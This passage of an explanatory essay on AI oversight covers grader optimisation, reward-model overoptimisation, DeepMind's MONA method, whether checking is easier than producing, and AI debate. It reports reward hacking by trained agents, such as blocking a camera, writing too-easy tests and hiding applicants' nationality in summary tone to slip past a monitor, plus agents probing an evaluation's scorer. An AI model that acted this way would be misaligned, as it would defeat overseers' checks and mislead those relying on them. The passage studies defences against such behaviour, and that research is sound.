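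Giving a rating of zero to anything that looks suspicious only works if the evaluator can recognise every suspicious plan. Capping the ratings at 1 lets good plans tie for first place, but bad plans can tie with them. An evaluator that gives 1 to a single plan written out in advance, and 0 to everything else, is impossible to fool, but it is useless for finding plans that nobody has thought of, which is usually why people want a capable planner.

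Critics of grader optimisation also object that it wastes effort, because one part of the system works to fool the evaluator while another works to prevent this. They prefer a design in which all the effort goes into the diamond.

### Whether a direct goal is safer

The critics add that an agent's own goals don't have to be perfect. Two students will probably both do well at school even if one cares a little more about grades and the other about learning. If an agent cares about diamonds, a slightly odd idea of what makes a good diamond might do little harm. A small error in an evaluator is more dangerous because an agent that seeks high ratings will look for it.

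Other researchers reply that a strong search is dangerous whenever its target is slightly wrong, even if the target is the agent's own goal. Suppose that during training the evaluators sometimes reward an agent for a convincing piece of glass. The agent might come to want clear, glittering stones on pedestals. It would then see filling the vault with cheap glass as a good way to get what it wants rather than a trick, while the developers would see an agent exploiting a mistake in the goal they gave it.

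This reply returns the dispute to how the agent is trained. An agent that seeks diamonds by definition avoids the problem of one that seeks high ratings, but someone has to produce such an agent, and most proposals for doing so involve rewarding an agent when it gets diamonds. If the evaluator makes mistakes in giving those rewards, the mistakes can affect what goal the agent learns.

The critics correctly answer that training might also fail to give a grader optimiser its intended goal, and that even if training succeeds, the agent will try to fool the evaluator. But these two problems together can carry less risk than the single problem of training a true diamond-seeker. Suppose training fails to produce a true diamond-seeker 40% of the time, but fails to produce the intended rating-seeker only 10% of the time, and a successfully trained rating-seeker fools its evaluator 20% of the time.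 On these figures, the rating-seeker goes wrong in 28% of cases (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20), so it is the safer choice. Nobody knows the real figures, and the critics would put the 20% much higher for a very capable agent.

Another advantage of ratings is that people don't have to decide everything in advance. If an evaluator isn't sure whether diamonds or sapphires matter more, it can give its highest rating to a plan that helps people find out. An agent whose values are fixed on diamonds has no reason to wait for the answer.

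It is also unclear how often training on ratings produces an agent that pursues ratings. The simulated figure that learned to do a backflip from people's choices probably learned only to do the backflip, without representing anyone's opinion of it. But METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in August 2026 that the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July seemed mainly to be trying to learn how their evaluation's scorer worked.

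### Considering fewer plans

People consider only a few of the possible plans. Someone going to the shops considers two or three routes, so they are unlikely to find one that exploits a deep flaw in their judgement. Critics of grader optimisation expect a sensible agent to plan similarly, improving one plan step by step and stopping when it is good enough.

An agent that considers only a few plans can still be choosing from the results of a long search. Suppose a financial adviser goes through a million investments and shows a client the three that look best on paper. The client compares only three, but all three were selected for looking good. We therefore need to know how an agent comes up with its few plans. If training shaped its habits of thought by rewarding whatever impressed an evaluator, much of the selection has already happened before the agent considers any plan.

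People consider few plans, yet they still join cults, fall for scams and invent disastrous ideologies. The critics point out that scammers are trying to deceive, so scams resemble the case of an AI seeking high ratings more than they resemble ordinary planning. But some people talk themselves into terrible ideas, and an AI system that did as much thinking as a whole society would have more chances to do the same.

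An agent might also refuse to search too widely. In the earlier example with heavy-tailed errors, the highest-rated of a million plans had a true value of about 0.05. An agent that knew this would rate the plan "search a million plans and carry out the one I rate highest" poorly, and would prefer a familiar plan worth 1. This needs no outside correction, because the agent evaluates the plan to search in the same way as any other plan.

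Asking the evaluator whether to search for highly rated plans makes sense for an agent that wants good results and knows that its judgement is fallible. It helps less with an agent that seeks high ratings, which could search privately and submit only the winning plan. In RLHF, the training procedure does the searching, and nobody asks the evaluator whether it should. The idea also needs some standard by which a high rating can be a mistake. People often use hindsight, as when they lose money on an investment they thought was safe and realise that they misjudged it. Hindsight doesn't help if the results are hidden, or if the plan has changed what the person approves of.

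Developers may not want to give up wide search, since it finds good plans as well as misleading ones. If planning proves useful, someone will build systems that plan, so it would be better to know how to make them safe.

### Evaluators that improve

An evaluator only has to be right about the plans its agent can find. A weak agent might never discover the flaws in a careful evaluator, and developers could improve the evaluator, perhaps with AI help, as the agent becomes more capable. The requirement that *q* be smaller than b⁻ⁿ would then be far too strict.

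This is a good objection to the claim that grader optimisation must fail, but keeping the evaluator as intelligent as the agent may not be enough. Con artists regularly deceive people as clever as themselves, because they can exploit any one weakness while their victims have to guard against all of them.

The risk also depends on how the evaluator's output is used. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that a main system is more likely to exploit a helper model overseeing it if the helper supplies its training signal than if the helper's output has little to do with what the main system is optimising, as with a tool that inspects its internal workings for unwanted goals. The paper also argues that giving the main system more computing power makes an exploit more likely. These are arguments rather than measurements, but they suggest keeping some checks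 out of training.

### When a higher score means a worse answer

Optimising too hard for an imperfect rating can make results worse even if the system has no goal of its own. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They needed the true quality of a huge number of answers, so they used a large reward model in place of the human evaluator. They trained smaller reward models on its ratings and optimised a language model to score highly on the smaller ones. As optimisation continued, the smaller models' scores kept rising, but the large model's scores rose at first and then fell.

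One way of optimising is to generate *n* answers and keep the one with the highest score. For this method, the improvement in the true score roughly followed the curve

d · (α − β · d)

Here *d* is the square root of the KL divergence between the selected answers and the original ones, and the constants α and β depend on the reward model. With reinforcement learning, log *d* replaced the *d* inside the brackets. The table gives values of the first curve for the invented constants α = 1 and β = 0.25.

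| Answers compared | d | Improvement in true score |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| About 150 | 2 | 1.00 |
| About 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| About 24 million | 4 | 0 |

Someone who saw only the small model's score would have no reason to stop at 150. Larger reward models, and ones trained on more judgements, allowed the "true" score to rise further. Since that score also came from a model, the experiment shows how one model's score diverges from another's, and people's errors may differ from a model's. Tian and colleagues' planner showed a similar pattern on the Wall task in 2026.

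### Rewarding steps instead of results

The language model in Gao's experiment couldn't change how the reward model worked, but an agent that acts over several steps can sometimes use an early step to influence how the evaluator will judge a later one. In *MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a training method that removes the incentive to do this.

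*Reward hacking* means getting a high reward in a way the designer wouldn't want. A single-step hack is one bad action that scores well, such as a flattering answer. A multi-step hack is a bad strategy that needs at least two steps to get the high score.

Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts each action to increase the reward at that step plus all the later rewards:

r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + …

MONA adjusts the action using only

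r₁ + A₁

where A₁ is the evaluator's *approval*, an estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The agent is short-sighted in that nothing that happens later affects how training judges the present action. It can still learn long plans, because the evaluator looks ahead on its behalf.

Approval can come from people, a reward model, or something as slow as a prediction market or a research project. It must not depend on what actually happened after the action.

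In one of the test environments, an agent on a grid with two boxes has to push one into a hole. It gets a reward of 1 for each box that goes in and loses 0.01 at every step. A camera watches the hole and ends the task when it sees a box go in. The agent can block the camera with one box, then push both into the hole unseen.

Suppose the honest solution takes 10 steps and the hack takes 25. The honest solution earns 0.90 and the hack earns 1.75, so ordinary reinforcement learning teaches the agent to block the camera. With MONA, the step that blocks the camera earns −0.01 plus whatever approval it gets. If the evaluator sees no use in pushing a box in front of the camera, the agent has no reason to do it, even if the evaluator doesn't realise that this is the start of a hack.

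Farquhar and colleagues also prove that an agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning could gain by controlling any later state or reward, whereas a MONA agent could gain only by controlling the current ones. These include the evaluator's current approval, so a MONA agent still has an incentive to make the evaluator think well of its next action.

### Tests with code, loans and a camera

Farquhar and colleagues trained agents with both methods in three environments, giving each method the same rewards.

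| Task | Multi-step hack | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write tests, then a program that passes them | Write correct tests that are too easy | High measured score, poor programs | Lower measured score, better programs |
| Summarise a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide | Hide the nationality in the summary | Decisions depend on nationality | Decisions don't depend on it |
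| Push one box into the hole | Block the camera and push in both | Learns the hack if it optimises far enough ahead | Pushes in one box |

The first two tasks used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from Google. In the programming task, another model rated whether the tests were correct, but not how much they covered. The agent trained in the ordinary way learned to write tests that all had the same right answer. If the tests for a prime-number checker use only even numbers above 2, a program that always answers "not prime" passes them all. Farquhar and colleagues ran the programs on better tests that the agents had never seen. The MONA agent did better on these, although it had scored lower in training. Both agents had tried writing tests with a single shared answer during training, but only ordinary training reinforced this.

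The researchers had told the model that it was a bad programmer and should write incorrect solutions, so that it would have room to improve. They acknowledge that this may have affected what it learned.

The data for the loan task were constructed so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary, and the decision had to rely on the summary alone. The ordinary agent scored higher than should have been possible without knowing the nationality, yet the monitor hardly ever penalised it, with penalties below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1.

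The agent had hidden the nationality in the tone of its summaries. It wrote a favourable summary of an application from a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", the agent wrote a summary that emphasised how little money was left over. Changing the nationalities in this way greatly reduced the ordinary agent's score but did not change the MONA agent's, which was about the best possible without using nationality.

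The monitor had little to do with this behavior, even though the agent seems to be learning to evade it. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's sign, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the agent still hid the information in its tone. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training. The result still shows that ordinary training can produce a hidden code that a monitor reading every word fails to detect.

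The camera task used a simple algorithm instead of a language model, which let the researchers vary how many steps ahead the agent was trained to optimize and how good the approval was. When they added noise to the approval, the fully short-sighted agent did the task less reliably. Training it to optimize a few more steps ahead restored its performance without bringing back the hack, even when the noise was large. But the researchers had calculated the approval from a policy that already did the task properly, so the experiment shows that MONA works with good approval but gives little evidence about whether people could provide it for a task they can't do themselves.

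Another experiment in the loan task generated approval automatically. A fixed copy of the model made a decision after each summary, and the quality of that decision became the summary's approval. Hacking returned because summaries that hid the nationality in their tone led the fixed copy to better decisions. Training was still short-sighted, so the hacking came from basing approval on the result.

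### What approval in advance costs

An evaluator who rewards results responds to a plan's real consequences (T in the earlier formulas), but judges them through observations that the plan may have corrupted. If the evaluator instead approves the plan in advance, the rating doesn't depend on those observations, but it does depend on the evaluator's forecast of the consequences, T̂. MONA therefore prevents some of the errors caused by lost information, but is more vulnerable to wrong predictions.

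Suppose the evaluator again overrates the guard dog and ranks it above locking the door, even though locking the door is safer. If the camera showed the results accurately, an agent rewarded for those results would learn to lock the door, but a MONA agent would learn to get a dog, and thefts would not change its training. The evaluator could revise its forecast after the thefts, but the more closely its approval depends on the agent's own results, the more reason the agent has to tamper with them.

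An AI trained with MONA also misses good plans that the evaluator doesn't understand. In 2016 AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA would have had great difficulty learning that move. In Go this would be a pure loss, because the rules settle who has won. Where evaluators can't reliably tell a good result from a bad one, a baffling plan might be brilliant, or it might exploit a flaw in the reward.

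A MONA agent can still do better than people, because recognising a good action can be easier than thinking of it. But Farquhar and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that current systems probably didn't need the method, and recommended better monitoring first. They also warned against using a monitor's output as a reward in ordinary training. An agent told to make money might start sending ransomware, and a scanner that checks its outgoing code would probably catch it. If training penalised the agent each time this happened, the agent might learn to compress the code so the scanner no longer recognised it.

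Single-step hacks are still possible under MONA. In the programming task, an agent could, in a single step, write a program that recognises each test and prints the expected answer. MONA also removes only the incentive for multi-step hacks that comes from reinforcement learning, so an agent that had learned to favour them elsewhere could still use them.

Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to make each step the largest unit that evaluators can judge accurately. If the steps are simple, the evaluator has much less to get right. With ten possible actions and 20 steps, it compares ten actions at a time instead of 10²⁰ whole plans. But a single step by a language model may be a long piece of text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens, so one paragraph can give a model that seeks high ratings far more ways to mislead the evaluator than the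 whole 20-step plan would.

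## Whether checking is easier than producing, and whether AI assistants can help

Approving an agent's steps in advance, as MONA does, works best when people can recognise good actions that they wouldn't have thought of themselves. Many researchers think people usually can. Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, argues that evaluating is easier than generating in a great many fields. Sports fans can tell who is winning a match they couldn't play in, and shoppers can tell which phone they prefer without being able to build one. Christiano holds a similar view. If they are right, people could hand difficult work to AI systems, including research on AI safety, and check the results.

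Leike accepts that checking is not always easier than producing. Encrypting a message is easier than breaking the encryption, and signing your name is easier than telling whether a scribble is your signature. The disagreement is about whether an AI system's plans are also harder to check than to produce.

### What the analogy with P and NP needs

Leike compares his claim to the belief, held by most computer scientists but unproven, that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but slow to find. Formally, the belief is that the class *NP* contains problems outside the class *P*. A problem is in P if a computer can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. It is in NP if every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check that quickly.

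Suppose someone has 40 parcels and wants to know whether any combination of them weighs exactly 500 kg. There are about a trillion combinations, but checking a suggested one takes at most 39 additions.

This works because everyone accepts a fixed, easy test before anyone suggests an answer. In the discussion of his essay *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth argues that most real problems have no such test. His example is finding the fridge that is best by his own long-term values. He couldn't write a test for this even with a perfect simulation of himself, because neither his statements nor his choices reliably reveal those values. A mathematical proof that one fridge is best wouldn't help either, since he couldn't tell whether its assumptions about his values were right.

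The definition of NP also guarantees quick checking only for claims that something exists. One input that makes a program fail proves that it has a bug. Proving by testing that it has no bug requires trying every input, and a program that takes a single 64-bit number has about 18 billion billion of them. An evaluator usually wants to know that a plan has no serious flaw, which is like proving that a program has no bug.

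### Defects that buyers miss

Wentworth expects that if he studied almost any object in his house, he would find defects he had never noticed but would have paid to avoid. For example, a desk and screen can hold someone's neck at a bad angle without their noticing, and the pain comes hours later. Buyers don't avoid defects they don't notice, so manufacturers have little reason to fix them. He expects AI systems' safety work to go wrong in the same way, because the people who ask for it won't know what to look for.

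Even a result that everyone can see may not show who did good work. Wentworth imagines a product that works only if all 100 workers do their parts correctly. If each worker has a 99% chance of doing so, the product fails 63% of the time. A worker who learns that it failed should raise the probability that their own part was faulty from 1% to only 1.6%.

Software can also be hard to check because it is hard to specify what it should do. A customer who receives a large program wants to know that it does what they need and has no security holes. Some tools can prove that a program meets a precise specification. But Wentworth says that writing the specification takes at least as much work as writing the program, and the customer may not understand what they want well enough to write it.

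All this gets worse if the author wants to mislead the checker because, like a con artist, they need to exploit only one weakness.

### Checking can be easier without being easy

A commenter who shares Christiano's view objects that Wentworth's essay argues against the wrong claim. Christiano claims that checking is *easier* than producing, and the defects in household goods show only that checking isn't *easy*. A bad fridge counts against his claim only if building a better one would take less work than noticing what is wrong with it. Another comment points out that someone who has no idea how to make a pepper grinder can easily tell whether it grinds pepper.

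This is a fair correction, but an evaluator needs more than the weaker claim. Suppose reviewing a program takes a hundredth of the time it took to write, and the reviewer has a 95% chance of catching each flaw. Checking is then far easier than producing. But if the program has 20 flaws, and the reviewer catches or misses each one independently, the chance of catching them all is only 36%. That may be acceptable if the worst remaining flaw is a nuisance, but not if it could be a disaster.

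Wentworth says his argument needs only one property that safety depends on and that is hard to check. His examples include whether a system is strategically deceiving people and whether it builds another AI system. A critic replied that people can check for many kinds of deception. Finding the simple kinds would warn developers that their training tends to produce deceptive systems, and they could change the training before subtler kinds appeared. This would help if the subtle kinds have the same causes as the simple ones.

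A checker can also refuse to judge difficult cases. If you ask for a pile of sand more than six inches high and get one that is barely over that, you don't need a precise ruler, because you can ask for a taller pile. Similarly, a customer can send back any program that is too complicated to follow. This deals with submissions that leave the checker unsure but, like a zero rating for suspicious plans, doesn't help with those that the checker confidently gets wrong.

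Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, gives a formal argument that, for a fixed yes-or-no question, checking need never be harder than producing, provided people can choose what counts as a proof. Suppose a method finds a proof whenever one exists and otherwise reports that there is none. A checker can ignore any submitted proof, run the method, and accept the answer if it finds a proof. Checking then takes exactly as much work as producing.

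Her argument accounts for some apparent counterexamples. It is easy to multiply two large prime numbers, but nobody knows a fast way to tell from the product alone that it has exactly two prime factors. The person who multiplied the primes had an easier task than the checker because they could choose which number to make. If they also hand over the two primes, anyone can check the product quickly. But the argument assumes that the checker can run the producer's method, and people usually ask an AI system for a plan because they can't run its method themselves.

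The most useful reply for AI safety is that a flaw is much easier to confirm than to find. It is very hard to tell whether a program has a security hole, but if someone points to a line of code and gives an input that breaks it, a programmer can confirm the flaw by running that input. People could therefore leave the search for flaws to AI systems and judge only the flaws those systems report.

Wentworth doubts that people can always confirm a real flaw. He points out that juries are notoriously unreliable, which suggests that a lawyer can expose a flaw in the other side's case without the jury recognizing it. This is weak evidence, because juries can go wrong for other reasons, such as misleading testimony that neither lawyer challenges. A more basic difficulty is knowing when to stop looking, because once an AI system reports no more flaws, people still have to decide whether none are left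 or the system has failed to find them.

### Which research people can evaluate

How well people can check work depends on the subject. In a 2025 essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Joe Carlsmith ranks research by how hard it is to evaluate.

| Kind of work | How people judge it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | A precise score | Getting better at predicting internet text |
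| Normal science | Experiments, predictions and mathematical proof | Biology, physics, most experiments on AI safety |
| Conceptual research | Thinking and arguing | Philosophy, futurism, overall strategies for AI safety |

Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about normal science because scientists have a good record of agreeing on what is right, but disagreements in philosophy and futurism last a very long time. He counts research as conceptual if nobody can test it before they have to judge it. A plan to do something untried and irreversible is hard to evaluate for the same reason.

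Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating an output and evaluating the process that produced it. Researchers often trust a colleague's work partly because they know the colleague is trying to get it right. They have less evidence of this for an AI system, although they can study how it behaves where they can check its work, and look at its internal activity. Carlsmith expects companies to put a lot of effort into evaluation anyway, because they also need it to automate other kinds of research.

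He suggests automating experimental safety research first, then using it to find better ways of evaluating conceptual work. He aims for AI systems that match the best human researchers, so people wouldn't have to evaluate superhuman work at this stage. He doubts that a large team of ordinary online workers could evaluate new research in string theory, even if they could divide it into small tasks and listen to AI systems debate it. Human physicists might likewise be unable to evaluate superhuman string theory.

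### Whether supervisors would keep up with planners

In December 2022, Christiano discussed a related worry with Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI safety company. They considered a model with two outputs, a planner that proposes actions and a supervisor that answers questions about the consequences of those actions. Both learn from the same data. A person uses the supervisor's answers to decide how much reward the planner gets.

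In Alfour's hypothetical example, the person and the supervisor can judge plans up to a day ahead, and the planner has learned to avoid bad plans of that length. The planner then becomes able to plan years ahead. It proposes a plan that will go badly wrong, and the person approves it because neither they nor the supervisor can judge such a long plan.

Christiano asked how the planner would have learned to plan years ahead without ever carrying out a plan that long. It might, for instance, use deductive reasoning or extend a method it had learned for a few steps to many. However it learned, he expected the supervisor to benefit from the same ability. Alfour suggested that the planner might learn by trying things in the world. For example, it might try ten ways of teaching itself and find that only the last worked. Christiano replied that the supervisor would see the results too.

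Alfour then also worried that the planner would gradually become part of a larger, harder-to-align system of tools and programs. Christiano answered that this would be a consequence of the planner's plans, so somebody would have to explain why the evaluation had missed it.

Christiano's question shows that a planner doesn't automatically outpace its supervisor as it becomes more capable. But a supervisor with access to everything the planner knows can still fail to use that knowledge in its answers. This is the human simulator problem again, and Christiano said his own work focused on it.

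### AI critics

Leike proposes that evaluators use AI assistants as critics. If one model writes a large program, another can point out possible bugs for a person to confirm. He describes a series of task levels. Level one consists of tasks that people can evaluate reliably on their own, such as confirming a reported bug, and developers can use these to train an assistant. Level two consists of tasks that people can evaluate with that assistant's help, such as writing the whole program. An assistant trained on level two tasks would then help people evaluate level three, and so on.

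Leike admits that people soon reach tasks where they can't tell whether to trust the assistant. A system might also detect that a task is too hard for the evaluators at its level, and that it can therefore do anything.

To measure whether an assistant helps, Leike recommends having an AI system insert a subtle flaw into a real answer. Researchers then show evaluators either the original or the flawed version, with or without the assistant, and count how often they find the flaw. In an experiment with summaries, people found more flaws when they could read a model's critiques, though Leike described the effect as still rather subtle. A member of his audience objected that evaluators might learn to spot altered answers rather than wrong ones.

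### Debate

A critic can also mislead people by reporting flaws that aren't real. In *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable AI systems argue for different answers and a person or a weaker model decides who is right. Each side can expose the other's false claims.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a program. The critic claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The author traces the function step by step, and the critic disputes a step that uses a software library. They turn out to disagree about which version of the library is running, which the judge can look up quickly without reading the rest of the program.

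Narrowing a dispute like this saves a lot of work. If an argument has a million steps and the debaters halve the disputed part each round, one step is left after 20 rounds. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) studies how much of a debate a judge has to inspect, and concludes that a few human judgements can be enough even for complex tasks.

In theory, debate can also settle claims that no flaw exists. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, a judge who can make only quick checks can reach the right answer to any problem in *PSPACE*. This is the class of problems that a computer can solve, given enough time, using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. It includes all of NP and is probably much larger.

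A dishonest debater can exploit the fact that real debaters have limited computing power. Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two huge primes. A quick test shows both her and her opponent, Bob, that the number isn't prime, but doesn't reveal its factors. Alice divides the possible values of the smaller factor into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Bob knows that one of these ten claims is false, but to find out which, he would have to factor the number, and nobody knows how to do that in a reasonable time.

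If Bob guesses, he picks the false claim one time in ten. Alice then divides that range into ten smaller ones, and he has to guess again. After three rounds, he has one chance in a thousand of having followed the error. When he guesses wrong, the judge looks at a true claim and sides with Alice. Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that it also arose naturally in earlier experiments.

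### Replacing the hunt for the flaw with probabilities

In *prover-estimator debate*, Bob only has to estimate how likely each of Alice's claims is to be true, rather than find the flaw.

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes. She gets a small starting reward that is larger, on average, the more his estimate favours her answer.
2. Alice states whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into smaller ones.
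3. Bob gives probabilities for the smaller claims. If they imply that his earlier figure was wrong in the direction Alice stated, she gains, and he loses, in proportion to the error.
4. Alice picks one of the smaller claims and they repeat the process with it. In the last round, a person's judgement replaces Bob's probabilities.

In the prime number example, Bob can say that the number is almost certainly not prime and that each range has a 90% chance of containing no factor. These figures are consistent, because exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor. Alice doesn't know which one it is either. If she picks a range, it probably contains no factor, and Bob's 90% is wrong by only 0.1. If she divides that range into ten, his error shrinks to about 0.01, so she gains very little by challenging him.

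Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two limits on what Alice can expect to earn in a debate with *d* levels:

honest Alice's payoff ≥ 1/ρ^(d+1)

any Alice's average payoff ≤ P(her answer is correct)/ρ^(d+1) + η

Here η is a small number that Bob can reduce by using more computing power, and ρ measures how fragile the argument is. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, an honest Alice receives a reward of at least 1/256, or about 0.004. If her answers are right only half the time, she receives at most about 0.002 plus η. Training Alice to increase her reward therefore favours correct answers. Bob needs more computing power than Alice, but not vastly more if each claim splits into only a few smaller ones.

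The limit on dishonest answers holds for any argument Alice makes, but the guarantee for honest answers requires a *stable* argument. An argument is stable if, when each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ · ε of being wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies find effective. If 400 of 600 studies are favourable, 100 of those 400 would have to be wrong to remove the majority. If those 100 are chosen at random, each favourable study has a 25% chance of being wrong, but the majority is certain to disappear. That certainty is four times 25%, so ρ is 4.

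Wentworth's product with 100 essential parts is much less stable. If one randomly chosen part is faulty, each part has a 1% chance of being the faulty one, but the product is certain to fail, so ρ is 100. Brown-Cohen and colleagues promise less work than checking the whole argument only when ρ is much smaller than the number of claims at each level. This kind of debate suits conclusions that rest on a lot of overlapping evidence. It tends to reject a correct argument in which every step is essential, because Bob can't tell it from a false one with a hidden flaw.

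The honest Alice also has to know the answer to every smaller claim, and the person judging the last round has to be right. An earlier version of the paper had a mistake in its main theorem because of how it defined stability. Three of the authors corrected the mistake in the July 2026 version.

### Experiments with human and model judges

Early experiments with debate gave mixed results. Short debates didn't improve people's answers to questions about a long text, but debate did better than a single adviser when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. When no text was hidden, model judges often did just as well answering the questions directly as they did with debate.

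*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people in total. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, argued both sides of questions about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as supersonic aircraft. Each side had three turns of up to 100 words. About half of the participants started with a false belief about the topic. For comparison, other participants took part in a *consultancy*, in which they questioned a single AI that argued for one of the two answers, whether or not that answer was correct.

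| What the judges did | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Questioned one consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Read a debate, then voted in groups, with confident votes counting more | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The gains from reading a debate about the same question and from voting were statistically significant. The improvement on related questions could easily be due to chance. Discussing the debate in a group did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

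The 16-point gain from debate makes it look more effective than it was. Judges started at 41.3% accuracy, so guessing at random would have gained them almost nine points. They finished 7.6 points above the 50% expected by chance. More encouragingly, they had some idea of when they were right. Accuracy was 61.3% overall and 74.0% among judgements with a confidence rating of at least 75 out of 100, in a sample that included the people who went on to discuss the debate.

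Developers would like to use models as judges, because people can't read millions of debates during training. The results with model judges were worse. Reading the debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that could be chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Three other models from OpenAI and Google showed no significant change. The strong models had little room to improve, since they already answered most questions correctly without the debates.

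Other researchers have used debate to supply the reward during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one player writes a solution, another criticises it, the first replies and a model judges the result. (RLAIF is like RLHF but uses feedback from an AI system.) Carro and colleagues describe it as the first evidence that training with debate reduces reward hacking compared with ordinary RLAIF. They report that in another 2026 experiment, Wells and colleagues improved accuracy in mathematics by training debaters with a weaker judge, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

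*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) likewise treats debate as a way to label answers for training rather than to help people answer questions. This is a harder test of debate because training gives the debaters many chances to discover which false arguments the judge accepts.

### Whether the truth is more persuasive

Debate relies on the truth having an advantage when both sides are equally skilled, because a convincing lie should be harder to tell than to refute. But an AI system can be very persuasive for reasons other than being right. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI changed attitudes more than ordinary people or elite competitive debaters did. The AI also beat 19 professional canvassers from a British firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations each. The canvassers shifted attitudes by 6.9 percentage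 points, and the AI shifted them by 5.9 points more.

The AI was also better than the canvassers at getting people to donate to charity. The people it talked to rated it higher on all seven methods that the researchers thought might encourage giving. One method, giving concrete information about what a donation achieves, could help someone make a good decision. Others, such as stirring up emotion, making people expect to regret not giving, and asking for gradually larger commitments, can work just as well for a bad cause.

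This is a good reason not to rely on a single AI assistant to explain whether a plan is safe. It doesn't test debate directly, because nobody equally skilled argued the other side. Carro and colleagues came closer by using the same model on both sides, and their human judges favoured the truth only modestly.

Carro and colleagues found some evidence against the premise using panels of model judges. They told some judges to start with a true belief and others with a false one, then had them read a debate and discuss it. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority abandoned a correct answer 16.5% of the time, but gave up a wrong answer for the correct one only 8.6% of the time. Panels that mixed different models and personas showed the reverse, with minority judges abandoning a correct answer 11.1% of the time and switching from a wrong answer to the correct one 27.8%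 of the time. The instructions may explain part of the result in the Claude panels, since a judge told to hold a false belief might have stuck to it more firmly.

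## How the gap changes as tasks get harder

The people who judged those debates had one question to answer and at most 600 words to read. An AI system that redesigns a factory or spends a month on a research project gives its evaluator much more to judge. As AI systems take on such work, evaluators can inspect a smaller share of it, and fewer people are qualified to inspect it. In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano points out that AI systems may have seen far more data about their field than any person has, and that they think quickly and are very numerous.

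The effects of harder tasks also tend to appear later. If a company starts one plan a week and learns each result a week later, at most one other plan is under way when the first failure appears. If results take a year, about 50 others are under way. An evaluator who can't wait that long has to rely on a forecast, and errors in forecasts can build up with every step. More of the work may also happen where the evaluator never sees it, inside machines or other companies.

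Results can be hard to judge even when the task is easy. An agent can easily send 10,000 emails, but nobody wants to read them all to check them. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a paper about legal responsibility for AI agents, cites a finding by Zhu and colleagues that human oversight scales worst when tasks are easy to do and hard to verify.

### Twenty places to look

Suppose a piece of work has one flaw in a random place, and a reviewer has time to inspect 20 places. If the flaw is visible at a single place, the reviewer will always find it when the work has 20 places, but rarely when it has 2,000. Some flaws only show when the reviewer compares two places, such as a valve in one drawing and the water pressure in another. As the work grows, these flaws become hard to find much sooner, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of places.

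| Places in the work | Chance of finding a flaw visible at one place | Chance of finding a flaw that shows only when comparing two places |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 100% |
| 200 | 10% | about 1% |
| 2,000 | 1% | about 0.01% |

The chance of finding the flaw may be even lower if the author chose where to put it. A reviewer who always reads the first 20 of 200 pages will never find a flaw on page 21. Picking the 20 pages at random gives the reviewer a 10% chance of reading the page with the flaw, wherever the author put it, but this doesn't help if the author has made the flaw hard to recognise.

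The reviewer in the example does better if the work has many flaws. Among 2,000 places with 100 random flaws, the reviewer has a 64% chance of finding at least one, about the same as among 200 places with 10 flaws. That is often enough to reject sloppy work. So a reviewer can still use spot checks to judge average quality as projects grow, but is very unlikely to find the one flaw that causes a disaster.

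Adding reviewers helps more with flaws that are visible in a single place than with flaws that show up only when someone compares two places. A hundred people who each inspect a different 20 places will cover all 2,000, but together they compare only about 1% of the pairs.

### Repairing the sensors

In Christiano's story about where this could lead, AI systems come to run factories, investments and armies, and their designs become too complicated for people to judge. People judge results instead, such as whether their savings grow and whether their cities survive in war games.

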